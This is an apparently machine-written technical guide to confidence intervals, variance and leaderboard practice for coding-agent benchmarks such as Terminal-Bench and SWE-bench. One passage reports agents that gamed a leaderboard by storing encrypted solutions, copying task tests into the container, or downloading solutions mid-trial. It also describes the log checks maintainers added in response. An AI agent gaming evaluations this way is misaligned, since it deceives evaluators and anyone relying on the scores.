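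Researchers disagree about which interval should be the default. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, argues that a same-task interval suits only special cases, such as a driving test whose questions are public, and criticises Terminal-Bench for publishing intervals that cover only run-to-run variation. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) considers the fixed benchmark the right target for reporting a result on a published benchmark or comparing two models on the same problems. Most people who read a coding score want to know how well the agent programs in general, so the new-task interval is the better default for a headline figure. A same-task interval is also correct if the evaluator labels it clearly. The label matters because two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy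 but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out.

### The variance of a score

Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the agent makes R runs. Its chance of solving task i is pᵢ. Two quantities determine how much the score varies:

- The *between-task variance*, B, is the variance of the pᵢ across tasks. It is large if the agent solves some tasks almost always and others almost never.
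- The *within-task variance*, W, is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is large if the agent solves many tasks only some of the time.

A single trial of task i has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging R trials divides this by R. If the evaluator also draws the task at random, its average result has variance B + W/R. Averaging over N independent tasks divides the whole expression by N:

- New tasks: variance of the score = (B + W/R) / N
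- Same tasks: variance of the score = W / (R × N)

The same-task formula does not include B because the tasks, and therefore their difficulty, stay the same. The square root of either variance is the *standard error*, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

For pass/fail results, B and W add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. At a pass rate of 70%, the total is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. An agent that always solves the same 70% of tasks has B = 0.21 and W = 0, while an agent that solves every task 70% of the time has B = 0 and W = 0.21. A single run cannot distinguish these agents, but it does give the new-task standard error, which is √(0.21/N) for both.

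### An example with 500 tasks

Suppose an agent has a pass rate of 70% on 500 tasks and a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured. Its within-task variance is 500 × 0.015² = 0.1125. The total variance of a pass/fail result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the between-task variance is 0.21 − 0.1125 = 0.0975.

| Runs | Standard error, new tasks | 95% interval | Standard error, same tasks | 95% interval |
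|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 points | ±4.0 | 1.50 points | ±2.9 |
| 2 | 1.75 | ±3.4 | 1.06 | ±2.1 |
| 5 | 1.55 | ±3.0 | 0.67 | ±1.3 |
| 10 | 1.47 | ±2.9 | 0.47 | ±0.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.40 | ±2.7 | 0 | ±0 |

Five runs reduce the same-task standard error by more than half, but the new-task standard error by only a quarter. No number of runs can bring the new-task interval below ±2.7 points, because the evaluator has only 500 tasks.

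A common mistake is to treat five runs as 2,500 independent trials, which gives a standard error of √(0.21/2,500), or 0.92 points. This is too small for estimating performance on new tasks, because five attempts at one task provide less information about the agent's general ability than one attempt at each of five tasks. For repeat runs on the same tasks, the figure is too large, because it treats lasting differences in difficulty between tasks as random variation.

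The choice of interval matters even more on small benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, for example, has 89 tasks. With a 50% pass rate and the same ratio of W to B, five runs would give an interval of ±3.4 points for those tasks and ±7.9 points for new ones.

### Estimating the two variances

The evaluator needs at least two trials per task to separate W from B. If an agent passes a share p̂ of its R trials at a task, the estimate of that task's variance is R/(R − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂). For example, three passes in five trials give 5/4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.30. W is the average of these estimates over all tasks. To get B, the evaluator subtracts W/R from the variance of the tasks' average results, because averages over a few trials differ partly by luck.

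An evaluator can also estimate run-to-run variation from the standard deviation of the run scores, but this wastes most of the data. Wang simulated five runs of 100 tasks that an agent solves half of the time. Estimates from the individual task results had about 500 times less variance than estimates from the five run totals, and were typically off by about 3% rather than 70%. Tasks with even odds favour the task-level estimate, but its advantage is large on other benchmarks too. The task-level estimate leaves out faults that many tasks share, such as a network outage, so the evaluator should still compare it with the spread of the run scores.

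Lowering the temperature to reduce W can increase B. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. W falls from 1/6 to 0, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The new-task interval from a single run stays the same width, but the minimum width it could approach with repeated runs becomes 1.7 times as large.

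### How much repetition can narrow an interval

For new tasks, the variance is (B + W)/N after one run and B/N after unlimited runs. Repetition can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + W/B, which Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) call the variance ceiling in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. In the 500-task example, the ceiling is 2.15. The width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 1 − 1/√2.15, or 32%.

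Zhou and colleagues measured the ceiling for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode. They gave each model five attempts at every problem with each of two prompts. They left two models out of their summary figures because the settings for those models were inconsistent or outside their control. For the other 14, the ceiling with the more detailed prompt ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Repetition could therefore narrow the intervals by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the highest ceiling.

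They also measured the error from pooling all the attempts. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%, and pooling gave an interval 8.6 points wide. The correct widths were 18.2 points for new problems and 4.1 for the same problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the same ones.

With correct new-task intervals, 99 problems were too few to separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on their leaderboard at the 95% level. GPT-4.1, for instance, was only 0.6 points ahead of GPT-4.1-mini. Most gaps remained unresolved even though the researchers compared each pair on the same resampled problems, which is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap.

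The 500-task example has more to gain from repetition because the agent in it is less consistent. On the LeetCode problems, about 80% of results were the same in all five attempts. The within-task variance in the example implies mixed results on roughly 42% to 56% of tasks. Agents can reach such a level: in *AgentLens* (2026), which ran GLM-5.1 five times on a set of agentic coding scenarios, 16 of 32 test cases had mixed results. But the researchers had chosen a mid-range model specifically to expose this variation. Other agents fall between the two:

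| Evaluation | Tasks with mixed results | Variance ceiling | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode problems, median model | 20% in five attempts | 1.34 | 14% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 27% in five | 1.3–1.5 | 12–17% |
| Small coding agent, 128 tasks | 27% in eight | 1.5 | 19% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 37% in five | 1.5–1.8 | 18–25% |
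| The 500-task example | 42–56% in five | 2.15 | 32% |

The ceilings for Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview follow from the shares of mixed results that Bjarnason and colleagues reported. The small agent, from *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), solved 19.5% of its trials and never solved 83 of the 128 tasks. Within-task variation made up 34% of the total. The example is therefore towards the high end.

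Zhou and colleagues caution against applying their figures elsewhere. The models wrote each solution in one response, without running commands or reading test results, and mostly at a temperature of 0.3. Higher temperatures usually make results less consistent and raise the ceiling, and a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty for the model would do the same. The estimates for individual models are also imprecise. The highest ceiling, 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash, had a 95% interval from 1.41 to 2.28.

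### More runs or more tasks

Adding tasks reduces both parts of the variance, while adding runs per task reduces only the within-task part. If suitable tasks already exist and each trial costs the same, an evaluator who wants a new-task interval should spread the trials over as many tasks as possible. In the example, 500 trials give a standard error of 2.05 points if the agent attempts 500 tasks once each, but 3.46 points if it attempts 100 tasks five times each.

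New tasks cost money, however, because somebody has to write them, build their containers and check their tests. Suppose preparing a task costs c_task and running a trial costs c_trial. A benchmark of N tasks and R runs then costs N × (c_task + R × c_trial). Zhou and colleagues find the number of runs that gives the smallest new-task variance for a fixed budget:

R* = √(W/B × c_task/c_trial)

Repetition is worth more if the agent is inconsistent or if tasks are expensive compared with trials. For the example, R* is 1.07 × √(c_task/c_trial). With invented prices of $50 per task and $2 per trial, the best number of runs is about five. A budget of $30,000 would buy:

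| Runs | Tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 577 | 1.91 points |
| 5 | 500 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 429 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 333 | 1.76 |

Going from five runs to ten hardly changes the precision, so the evaluator needs only a rough estimate of the costs. On the LeetCode problems, the researchers calculated that five runs would be best if a new problem cost about 88 times as much as one attempt.

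Most evaluators use a published benchmark and can't add tasks to it, but they can run it two or three times to estimate W and B, then use the ceiling to decide whether more runs are worthwhile. A pilot this small gives only a rough estimate. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half of their problems and compared it with the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large relative to the median ceiling of 1.34. A same-task interval is easier to plan for, because its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs. In the example, nine runs would bring it within ±1 point.

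### Resampling by task

The evaluator can also estimate a new-task interval by resampling, a method called the bootstrap. A program draws N tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculates the score on the drawn tasks. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Each drawn task must keep all its trials together:

```python
from random import choices
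from statistics import mean

def new_task_interval(results, draws=10_000):
    # results[i] holds every verdict for task i, such as [1, 0, 1, 1, 1]
    averages = [mean(trials) for trials in results]
    scores = sorted(mean(choices(averages, k=len(averages)))
                    for _ in range(draws))
    return scores[int(0.025 * draws)], scores[int(0.975 * draws)]
```

Resampling individual trials instead of whole tasks would wrongly treat the trials as independent. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), which used 15 tasks with five trials each, therefore resampled whole tasks. Intervals based on individual trials were typically about 1.5 times narrower.

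Zhou and colleagues add a step that redraws the runs within each chosen task, which they acknowledge counts part of the run-to-run variation twice. On simulated results resembling their own, this step widened the intervals by less than 5%. With or without it, the intervals contained the true value in about 94% to 96% of cases, compared with only 60% to 72% for the pooled interval. The double counting is larger for a less consistent agent, about 7% in the 500-task example with five runs, so the simpler version above is preferable.

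Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a plain average over many tasks, because dividing the standard deviation of the tasks' averages by √N, where N is the number of tasks, gives almost the same standard error. Both methods fail if an agent passes every trial, because the results don't vary and the interval has zero width. An agent that solves all of 15 tasks could still have a true pass rate as low as 82%, since an agent with that rate would solve all 15 about 5% of the time (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05).

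### Related tasks from one repository

The formulas so far assume that the tasks are independent. Tasks from the same project may not be, because an agent that understands Django's code well is likely to do better on many Django tasks at once. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which groups related tasks:

1. Subtract the overall score from each task's average result.
2. Add up these differences within each group, and square each group's total.
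3. Add the squares together, divide by N², and take the square root.

If two related tasks both score 0.3 above the overall score, they contribute (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36 to the sum of squares. Treating them as independent would give 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

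Repositories have a smaller effect than shared passages, but not a negligible one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) analysed 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that differences between repositories accounted for 3.4% of the variance in results for the median submission. With m tasks from each repository and a share ρ of the variance between repositories, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect, so even a small share matters when m is large. If the 500 tasks were split equally among 12 repositories, this factor would be about 2.4, and the standard error would rise from 2.05 to about 3.2 points. The true effect is probably larger, because Django supplies nearly half of the tasks.

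This correction, which widens the interval, is appropriate when the evaluator wants to generalize to bugs from other Python projects. The ordinary standard error is enough for new bugs from the same 12 projects in the same proportions, and a same-task interval needs no correction.

Resampling whole repositories seems a natural way to obtain the wider interval, but it works badly when there are few of them. Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks from between one and eight repositories and checked how often a nominal 95% interval contained the submission's score on all 500 tasks:

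| Repositories in the sample | Coverage when resampling repositories |
|---|---|
| 8 | 91% |
| 4 | 82% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 1 | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other agents' published results on the same benchmark and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 94% or 95%. Results from as few as three earlier submissions were enough. However, ρ varied considerably between submissions, so evaluators should recalculate it once they have their own results.

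Evaluators who save money by running only part of a benchmark should also consider how many repositories it covers. In Qiu's experiments, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. Five tasks from each of eight repositories gave slightly more precision than 40 random ones. But picking repositories with equal probability changed the mix of projects and lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. The interval does not include this error.

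### Scores selected for being high

All these intervals assume that the evaluator chose the agent before seeing its score. The top score on a leaderboard is likely to be too high, because an agent is more likely to come first if it was lucky. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified with 173 entries. They repeatedly split the 500 tasks into random halves, found the best entry on one half and scored it on the other, where its score was 1.96 points lower on average.

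The bias is smaller with all 500 tasks. The researchers estimated it at 0.9 points for the two tied leaders, and correcting for it would lower their score from 79.2% to 78.3%. A wider interval around 79.2% would not correct the bias, because the error is in one direction. In 2025 the benchmark's top score rose 13 times, and seven of those increases were smaller than the estimated bias.

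## How leaderboards handle repeats, settings and versions

A leaderboard compares agents that different people may have run on different machines, months apart. How comparable the scores are depends on the leaderboard's rules about repeated trials, settings and benchmark versions.

### Who runs the agents, and how often

Anyone can submit results to the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard through Harbor. Harbor's rules require at least five trials per task and forbid custom time limits or resources. The software checks these settings and the version of every task, and then a language model examines the logs of the agent's actions. The leaderboard's administrators make the final decision. Uploaded trials become public, and submitters generally can't edit or delete them.

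Requiring five trials limits how much a team can gain from luck. Suppose an agent's average over five runs has a 95% margin of ±3.4 points, as in the earlier 89-task example. A team that reported only the best of the five runs would overstate the agent's score by about 4.5 points on average. If it ran two full sets of five and submitted the better average, it would gain only about one point. Harbor can't prevent a team from running extra sets, because it can check only the jobs the team uploads.

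Other leaderboards don't accept outside runs for their main comparison. In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) objected that teams usually run and report their own SWE-bench results, which lets them present the best of several attempts as pass@1. They therefore run every model five times themselves, with the same scaffold and prompts. They also keep adding recent tasks from GitHub, so models are less likely to have seen the answers in training. SWE-rebench (2026) lists the results by month.

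| Scores | Who runs the agents | Scaffold | Trials per task | Tasks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Submitters or maintainers | Any | At least five, with a margin | 89 tasks, each with its own limits |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Maintainers | Chosen for each model | Five, with a margin | 66 tasks, eight hours each |
| SWE-rebench, February 2026 | Its own team | The same for every model, plus a few products for reference | Five, with a standard error | 57 tasks, 128,000-token context |
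| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI | The same by default | Not stated | 484 tasks, 2 million uncached tokens each |
| Scale AI, SWE-Bench Pro, September 2026 | Scale AI | Standard, with exceptions | Score is pass@1 | 731 tasks |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Anthropic | Terminus-2, or Codex for OpenAI's models | 5 to 15 | 89 tasks, up to three times the specified resources |

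The entry for SWE-Bench Pro describes the first version of the benchmark. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, reported in mid-September that a footnote on Scale AI's leaderboard marked the top three results as runs with mini-SWE-agent. A reader who skipped the footnote could easily have assumed that all the models used the same scaffold.

SWE-bench published new results for current models in February 2026. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noted that every model received the same system prompt. The shared prompt makes the comparison fair, but the results don't measure how much a model would gain from a scaffold or prompt tuned to it.

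Ehrenberg (2026) announced in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that Senior SWE-Bench would run each model three times and report both pass@3 and pass^3. Language models judge part of the work, so the benchmark's maintainers also replaced the single judge with a panel to reduce grading noise.

### What laboratories disclose about their own runs

Laboratories choose their own settings for the scores they publish with a new model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic sampled each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task 5 to 15 times in staggered batches, according to details Buchanan and colleagues cite. Anthropic ran OpenAI's models with Codex and the others with Terminus-2. This probably helped OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.4 later scored about 20 points higher with Codex under normal time limits.

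AI labs have also left different tasks out of their SWE-bench Verified runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and all 500 for later models. Epoch itself excludes 16 tasks. Using SWE-bench's published results for GPT-5 Mini, it estimated that this would change the model's score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The exclusions could raise a score by at most 3.2 points, which would happen if an agent solved every other task and none of the 16. Epoch considers such a large effect unlikely because at least one published run had solved 11 of them.

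Differences in what the agent can access may matter more. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent eight processors and 16 GB of memory. It also removed the project's version history from the container and blocked GitHub's main addresses, so that the agent couldn't look up the accepted repair. The Center warns that the official Harbor images may lack these protections. Another evaluator could therefore use the same 731 tasks, memory and scaffold and still get a higher score if the agent looked up some of the answers.

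### What the published margins mean

The ± sign means different things on different leaderboards. On SWE-rebench, it is one standard error, calculated from five runs. For the February 2026 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3% ± 0.66 and GPT-5.2 second with 64.4% ± 1.85. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the run-to-run variation, so a 95% interval extends about 2.8 standard errors either side of the score, which is ±1.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and ±5.1 for GPT-5.2.

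Terminal-Bench's margins appear to be 95% intervals. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the benchmark and keeps copies of its leaderboards, describes the version 2.0 margins that way, but for version 4.0 it says only that the margin reflects run-to-run variance. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 4.0 with 64.8% ± 3.1. With five runs of 66 independent tasks, the standard error at this pass rate can't exceed 2.6 points, so the 3.1-point margin must be wider than one standard error.

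If ±3.1 is a 95% interval for the score on these 66 tasks, the interval for new tasks of the same kind would be nearly ±10 points. For SWE-rebench's leader it would be about ±12 points, because the February set has only 57 tasks. The published margins on both leaderboards are therefore much too narrow if the scores are read as estimates of general ability.

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) uses a third method for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, drawing each agent's error bar from its lowest score to its highest. The bars tend to grow with more runs, even though more runs make an agent's average more precise. Several agents have had only one run, so their bars have no length and their scores can look exact despite being the least certain.

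### Central runs and submitted runs

A central team can give every model the same scaffold, limits and number of trials, and it has no reason to hide a bad run. But it has to pay for all the runs. The published costs for 22 of the 23 entries on the Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard total about $80,000 and range from $100 for GPT-6 Luna to $9,600 for Sonnet 5. Terminal-Bench discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI, whose models appear on the leaderboard, helped fund the runs through grants.

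Submissions move most of the cost to the people who build the agents. They also bring in agents that a central team might never have chosen or been able to run. However, the maintainers then have to check other people's work, and Terminal-Bench has documented several ways in which submitters gained an unfair advantage on its leaderboards:

- OB-1, the agent from the time-limit case, had encrypted solutions stored in its program. The maintainers removed it, and OpenBlock apologised.
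- QuantFlow's agent Pilot copied each task's tests into the container during setup. QuantFlow said this was an accident, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit.
- ForgeCode's agent began each trial by writing a file of notes for itself. In several trials it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in that file, so the maintainers changed those results to zero.

Running these agents five times with the correct limits would have given the same inflated scores. The maintainers responded by requiring full logs for every passing trial and having an agent check them for cheating. Checking only passing trials makes sense because cheating turns failures into passes, but it misses trials that failed unfairly, for example because the model service was down.

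Central teams can also make mistakes that an agent's developers would notice. On SWE-rebench, Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% with the common scaffold and 58.4% in Claude Code, the product Anthropic built for its models. The team explains that products like Claude Code may ask a question or wait for confirmation, which can end an automatic run without a patch. On an earlier Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, three Claude models each scored 2.7 to 4.3 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus-2. The two benchmarks used different tasks and common scaffolds, so the comparison doesn't prove that SWE-rebench's setup lowered Claude Code's score, but it makes this more likely.

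Central runs with one scaffold are therefore better evidence for comparing models. Submitted runs can better show what a complete agent can do when its developers configure it, as long as others can inspect the logs. A leaderboard that mixes the two should label each entry, as the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard did for results that a team member had run and verified.

### Finding the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0

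Faulty tasks can produce wrong scores even when all agents follow the same rules. Terminal-Bench 2.0 went through human review, checks by language models and tests for loopholes before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports that were still open. Buchanan and colleagues investigated these reports, audited the whole benchmark and found that 28 of its 89 tasks needed repair. Z.ai had already identified 11 of them, five came from other public reports, and the audit added 14. These counts total 30 because some tasks came from more than one source.

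The audit used language-model agents in three roles. The first collected each task's files, old logs and user reports. The second looked for a defect and drafted a repair, and the third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. The maintainers reviewed every proposal, so none of the agents could change the benchmark.

The faults fell into three categories, and some tasks had more than one:

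| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tests disagreed | 16 | 57% |
| Something outside the task had changed since release | 12 | 43% |
| The environment or resource limits were inadequate | 8 | 29% |

In query-optimize, for instance, the tests required the agent to leave a database file unchanged byte for byte, but the instructions didn't say so until the maintainers added the requirement. More often, the maintainers changed the test so that it accepted any correct solution. Z.ai's repaired version, Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified, usually changed the instructions to describe what the test checked. Buchanan and colleagues object that this can give away part of the solution. Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it could not view images, which suits some models and handicaps others. A score on "repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0" could therefore refer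 to either of two different benchmarks.

Human review was essential. The workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 (57.1%) were on the final list of repairs. It missed eight of the 28 tasks on that list, so it caught 71.4% of the faulty tasks. These figures probably overstate the workflow's accuracy, because it helped determine which tasks went on the list.

The researchers then tried the workflow on 34 tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from many other benchmarks. Harbor-Index's maintainers reviewed all the tasks by hand and confirmed 12 of the 14 the workflow had flagged. But the workflow missed two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks. It also missed a task with random grading, which repeated reference runs might have exposed.

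### Scoring 19 agents before and after the repairs

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both version 2.0 and the repaired version 2.1. They write in their abstract that accuracy increased by over 10 percentage points, but only individual agents gained that much. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1 points, a figure Terminal-Bench also reported when it released version 2.1. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, scored lower after the repairs. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so agents that could rarely solve hard tasks had little to gain.

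The pass rates that the researchers published for each repaired task imply that the repairs raised the average score by about 4.2 points. Five tasks contributed 3.4 points of this:

| Task | Average pass rate in 2.0 | Average pass rate in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% |

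The old tests for these tasks often rejected agents' valid solutions. The faults also distorted measures of efficiency. In an earlier version of the paper, Buchanan and colleagues estimated that 28.8% of the tokens in failed trials on the changed tasks had gone into work that counts as solvable under version 2.1.

The order of the agents changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958 (95% interval 0.881 to 0.979), where 1 would mean an identical order. With 19 agents and no ties, this corresponds to a typical move of one or two places. No agent moved by more than three places, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 was one that rose by three.

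Some of these moves may be due to chance, because the researchers ran the agents again on the new version, and agents with similar scores can swap places between two runs of the same benchmark. But chance is unlikely to explain the 12.1-point gain, especially since several of the repaired tasks had rejected almost every solution before.

An agent's new score can't be calculated reliably from its old one. The best-fit line for the 19 agents is the old score times 1.04, plus 2.1 points, which gives 64.5% for an agent that had scored 60%. For Claude Code with Opus 4.6, this estimate would have been more than seven points too low.

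### Version numbers that say what to rerun

Evaluators who want to move old results to a repaired benchmark need to know which trials are still valid. Terminal-Bench now uses a form of semantic versioning, a convention in which each part of a software version number signals a different kind of change. Terminal-Bench defines the parts like this:

| Part that increases | What changed | What to do with old trials |
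|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0.0 to 4.0.0 | The agent's conditions, such as tasks, instructions, data, tools or resources | Rerun the agent |
| Second, as in 4.0.0 to 4.1.0 | The tests or other grading | Regrade the saved work |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation, a flaky reference solution or an unpinned dependency | Reuse the results |

The maintainers called the release version 4.0 because they had changed the resource limits, although it contained no new tasks and many users would have expected 3.1. They also removed eight tasks: two that the latest models of every size always solved, two that models refused, two with public solutions, and two with unresolved faults. Removing tasks does not by itself require new trials, because anyone with the old results can recalculate the score on the remaining tasks.

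A later release, Terminal-Bench 4.1, keeps the same 66 tasks and repairs their tests, according to Snorkel AI. Under the rules, agents that ran on 4.0 should need only regrading.

Regrading depends on a change the maintainers made in version 3.0. Before that, the harness ran the tests in the agent's own container. According to Terminal-Bench, it now copies the files the agent produced into a separate container for grading and keeps them. If a test is too strict, the maintainers can correct it and regrade the same files without paying to run the model again.

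Each task also has its own version number, which limits the work further. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that the version number for the whole benchmark follows the largest change in any task, but only the changed tasks need new results. Suppose a release corrects the instructions of one task and the tests of five others. For an agent with five trials on each of 66 tasks, the evaluator would rerun five trials, regrade 25 and reuse 300. At the average cost per trial of Sonnet 5's full run, the five new trials would cost about $145, compared with $9,600 for all 330.

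Pinning a dependency leaves scores unchanged only if earlier trials used the pinned version. If the dependency had already drifted, some of the trials whose results are reused would have run under different conditions. A reference run can show whether the task works after the change, but comparing package versions in the old logs is a better way to decide whether to keep the old results.

Evaluators can version their own setup in the same way. Epoch AI changed its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, which raised scores significantly even though the tasks were the same. It called the new setup version 2.0.0, reran key models and removed older results from its default chart. It has since made three smaller updates, reaching version 2.0.3, and does not expect them to affect existing scores.

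### Continuous repair or a frozen benchmark

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench argue in *Continuous Benchmarks* that benchmarks are software and need regular maintenance. A typical task in version 3.0 has 20 files and about 4,000 lines of code, so a reviewer can't expect to find every fault before release. New agents also find valid solutions and loopholes that nobody had thought of. Frequent releases let the maintainers correct these faults and replace tasks that have become too easy.

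Harder tasks can also separate agents that an old benchmark no longer distinguishes well. In September 2026, the top four entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard were within 0.7 points of each other. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on version 3.0, when both ran in Claude Code.

A frozen benchmark makes it easier to compare models over several years. After a repair or a new set of tasks, new scores aren't directly comparable with old ones, and evaluators can't rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. SWE-rebench changes every month, and only 34 of the 97 entries on its leaderboard had a score for the February 2026 tasks. Its team also changed the method that month by removing worked examples from the prompt, dropping a limit of 80 steps and giving agents the names of functions that some tests call. A model's improvement from January to February could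 have come from any of these changes.

Maintainers who keep repairing a benchmark also have more influence over its results. They often find faults by reading the logs of agents on the leaderboard. If they look mainly at failures by the strongest agents, they will fix more tests that wrongly reject those agents' solutions than tests that wrongly reject other approaches. They can reduce this bias by also looking at passes and inviting reports from every developer.

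However, a benchmark's scores can change even when its files are frozen, as the drift in Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed. Keeping its faulty tests would also have kept the scores wrong, with some agents losing far more points than others.

The best compromise is to freeze each numbered release and put all repairs in the next one. The old images, tests and results should remain available so that researchers can finish a comparison on the version they started with. Maintainers can run several agents on both the old and new versions and publish both sets of scores. These agents should differ in strength and scaffold, because the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 helped some agents much more than others.

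Versioning works only if people who quote a score also give the version. Terminal-Bench asks model developers to cite the exact version tag and refer to the matching leaderboard. Without the version, a Terminal-Bench score of 44.5% could be a poor result on version 2.1 or Fable 5's result on version 4.0.

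## Deciding whether two scores differ

Suppose agent A scores 70% on a 500-task benchmark and agent B scores 72%. Even if both scores come from the same version of the benchmark, B's lead could be due to a different setup or to luck. An evaluator can check this in five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, decide how large a difference would change the decision.
2. Match the benchmark version, task set, scaffold, resource limits and rule for crashed trials.
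3. Pair the two agents' results task by task.
4. Compute the difference and its 95% interval.
5. Compare the interval with the difference chosen in the first step.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends setting the threshold for an improvement before seeing the scores, so that the observed gap can't influence it. The right threshold depends on the decision. A team might switch to an agent that costs the same for a gain of one point, but want five points from an agent that costs twice as much.

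### Matching the conditions

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed results that teams submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty entries on the whole leaderboard spanned only 8.8 points. The teams worked at different times and with different amounts of effort, so the scaffolds may not explain the whole range.

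An evaluator can't correct for a scaffold by adding a fixed number of points, because the better scaffold depends on the model. In the same data, the scaffolds Agentless and EPAM's AI/Run ranked in one order with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in the opposite order with GPT-4o.

An evaluator can correct some mismatches between two evaluations using published task-level results. If one agent skipped some tasks, the evaluator can compare both agents on the tasks they share, and if the crash rules differ, the evaluator can recount the crashes under one rule. If the scaffolds, memory limits or time limits differ, the evaluator needs new runs. Matching task names don't guarantee that the tasks are the same. Jarmak rejected one planned comparison because one system would have received the original repository and the other a transformed copy of it.

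### How far luck can move the difference

If the conditions match and each agent's score has a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, n runs of each agent give a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/n) points for the difference between their mean scores. The 2 is there because the variances of the two means add.

With one run each, the standard error is 2.12 points and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about ±4.2 points. The interval for B's 2-point lead is therefore −2.2 to 6.2, so A could still be the better agent. With five runs each, the margin is ±1.9 points and the interval is 0.1 to 3.9, which just excludes zero.

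Both margins apply to repeated runs on the same 500 tasks. They assume that the evaluator knows the standard deviation well, for example from task-level results. An evaluator who estimates it only from the ten run scores should replace 1.96 with 2.31. The margin then grows to ±2.2 points, and the interval includes zero again.

### How many runs to plan

*Power* is the probability that a comparison detects a real difference of a given size. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate the number of runs each agent needs from the standard deviation σ and the difference Δ that the evaluator wants to detect:

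n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Halving the difference or doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of runs. Detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 runs per agent at the lowest standard deviation in the experiments, 0.7 points, and 13 at the highest, 1.8 points.

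The table applies the same assumptions to different numbers of runs, again for a fixed set of tasks:

| Runs per agent | 95% margin on the difference | Chance of detecting a true 2-point lead | Chance of detecting a true 1-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4.2 points | 16% | 8% |
| 2 | ±2.9 | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | ±1.9 | 56% | 18% |
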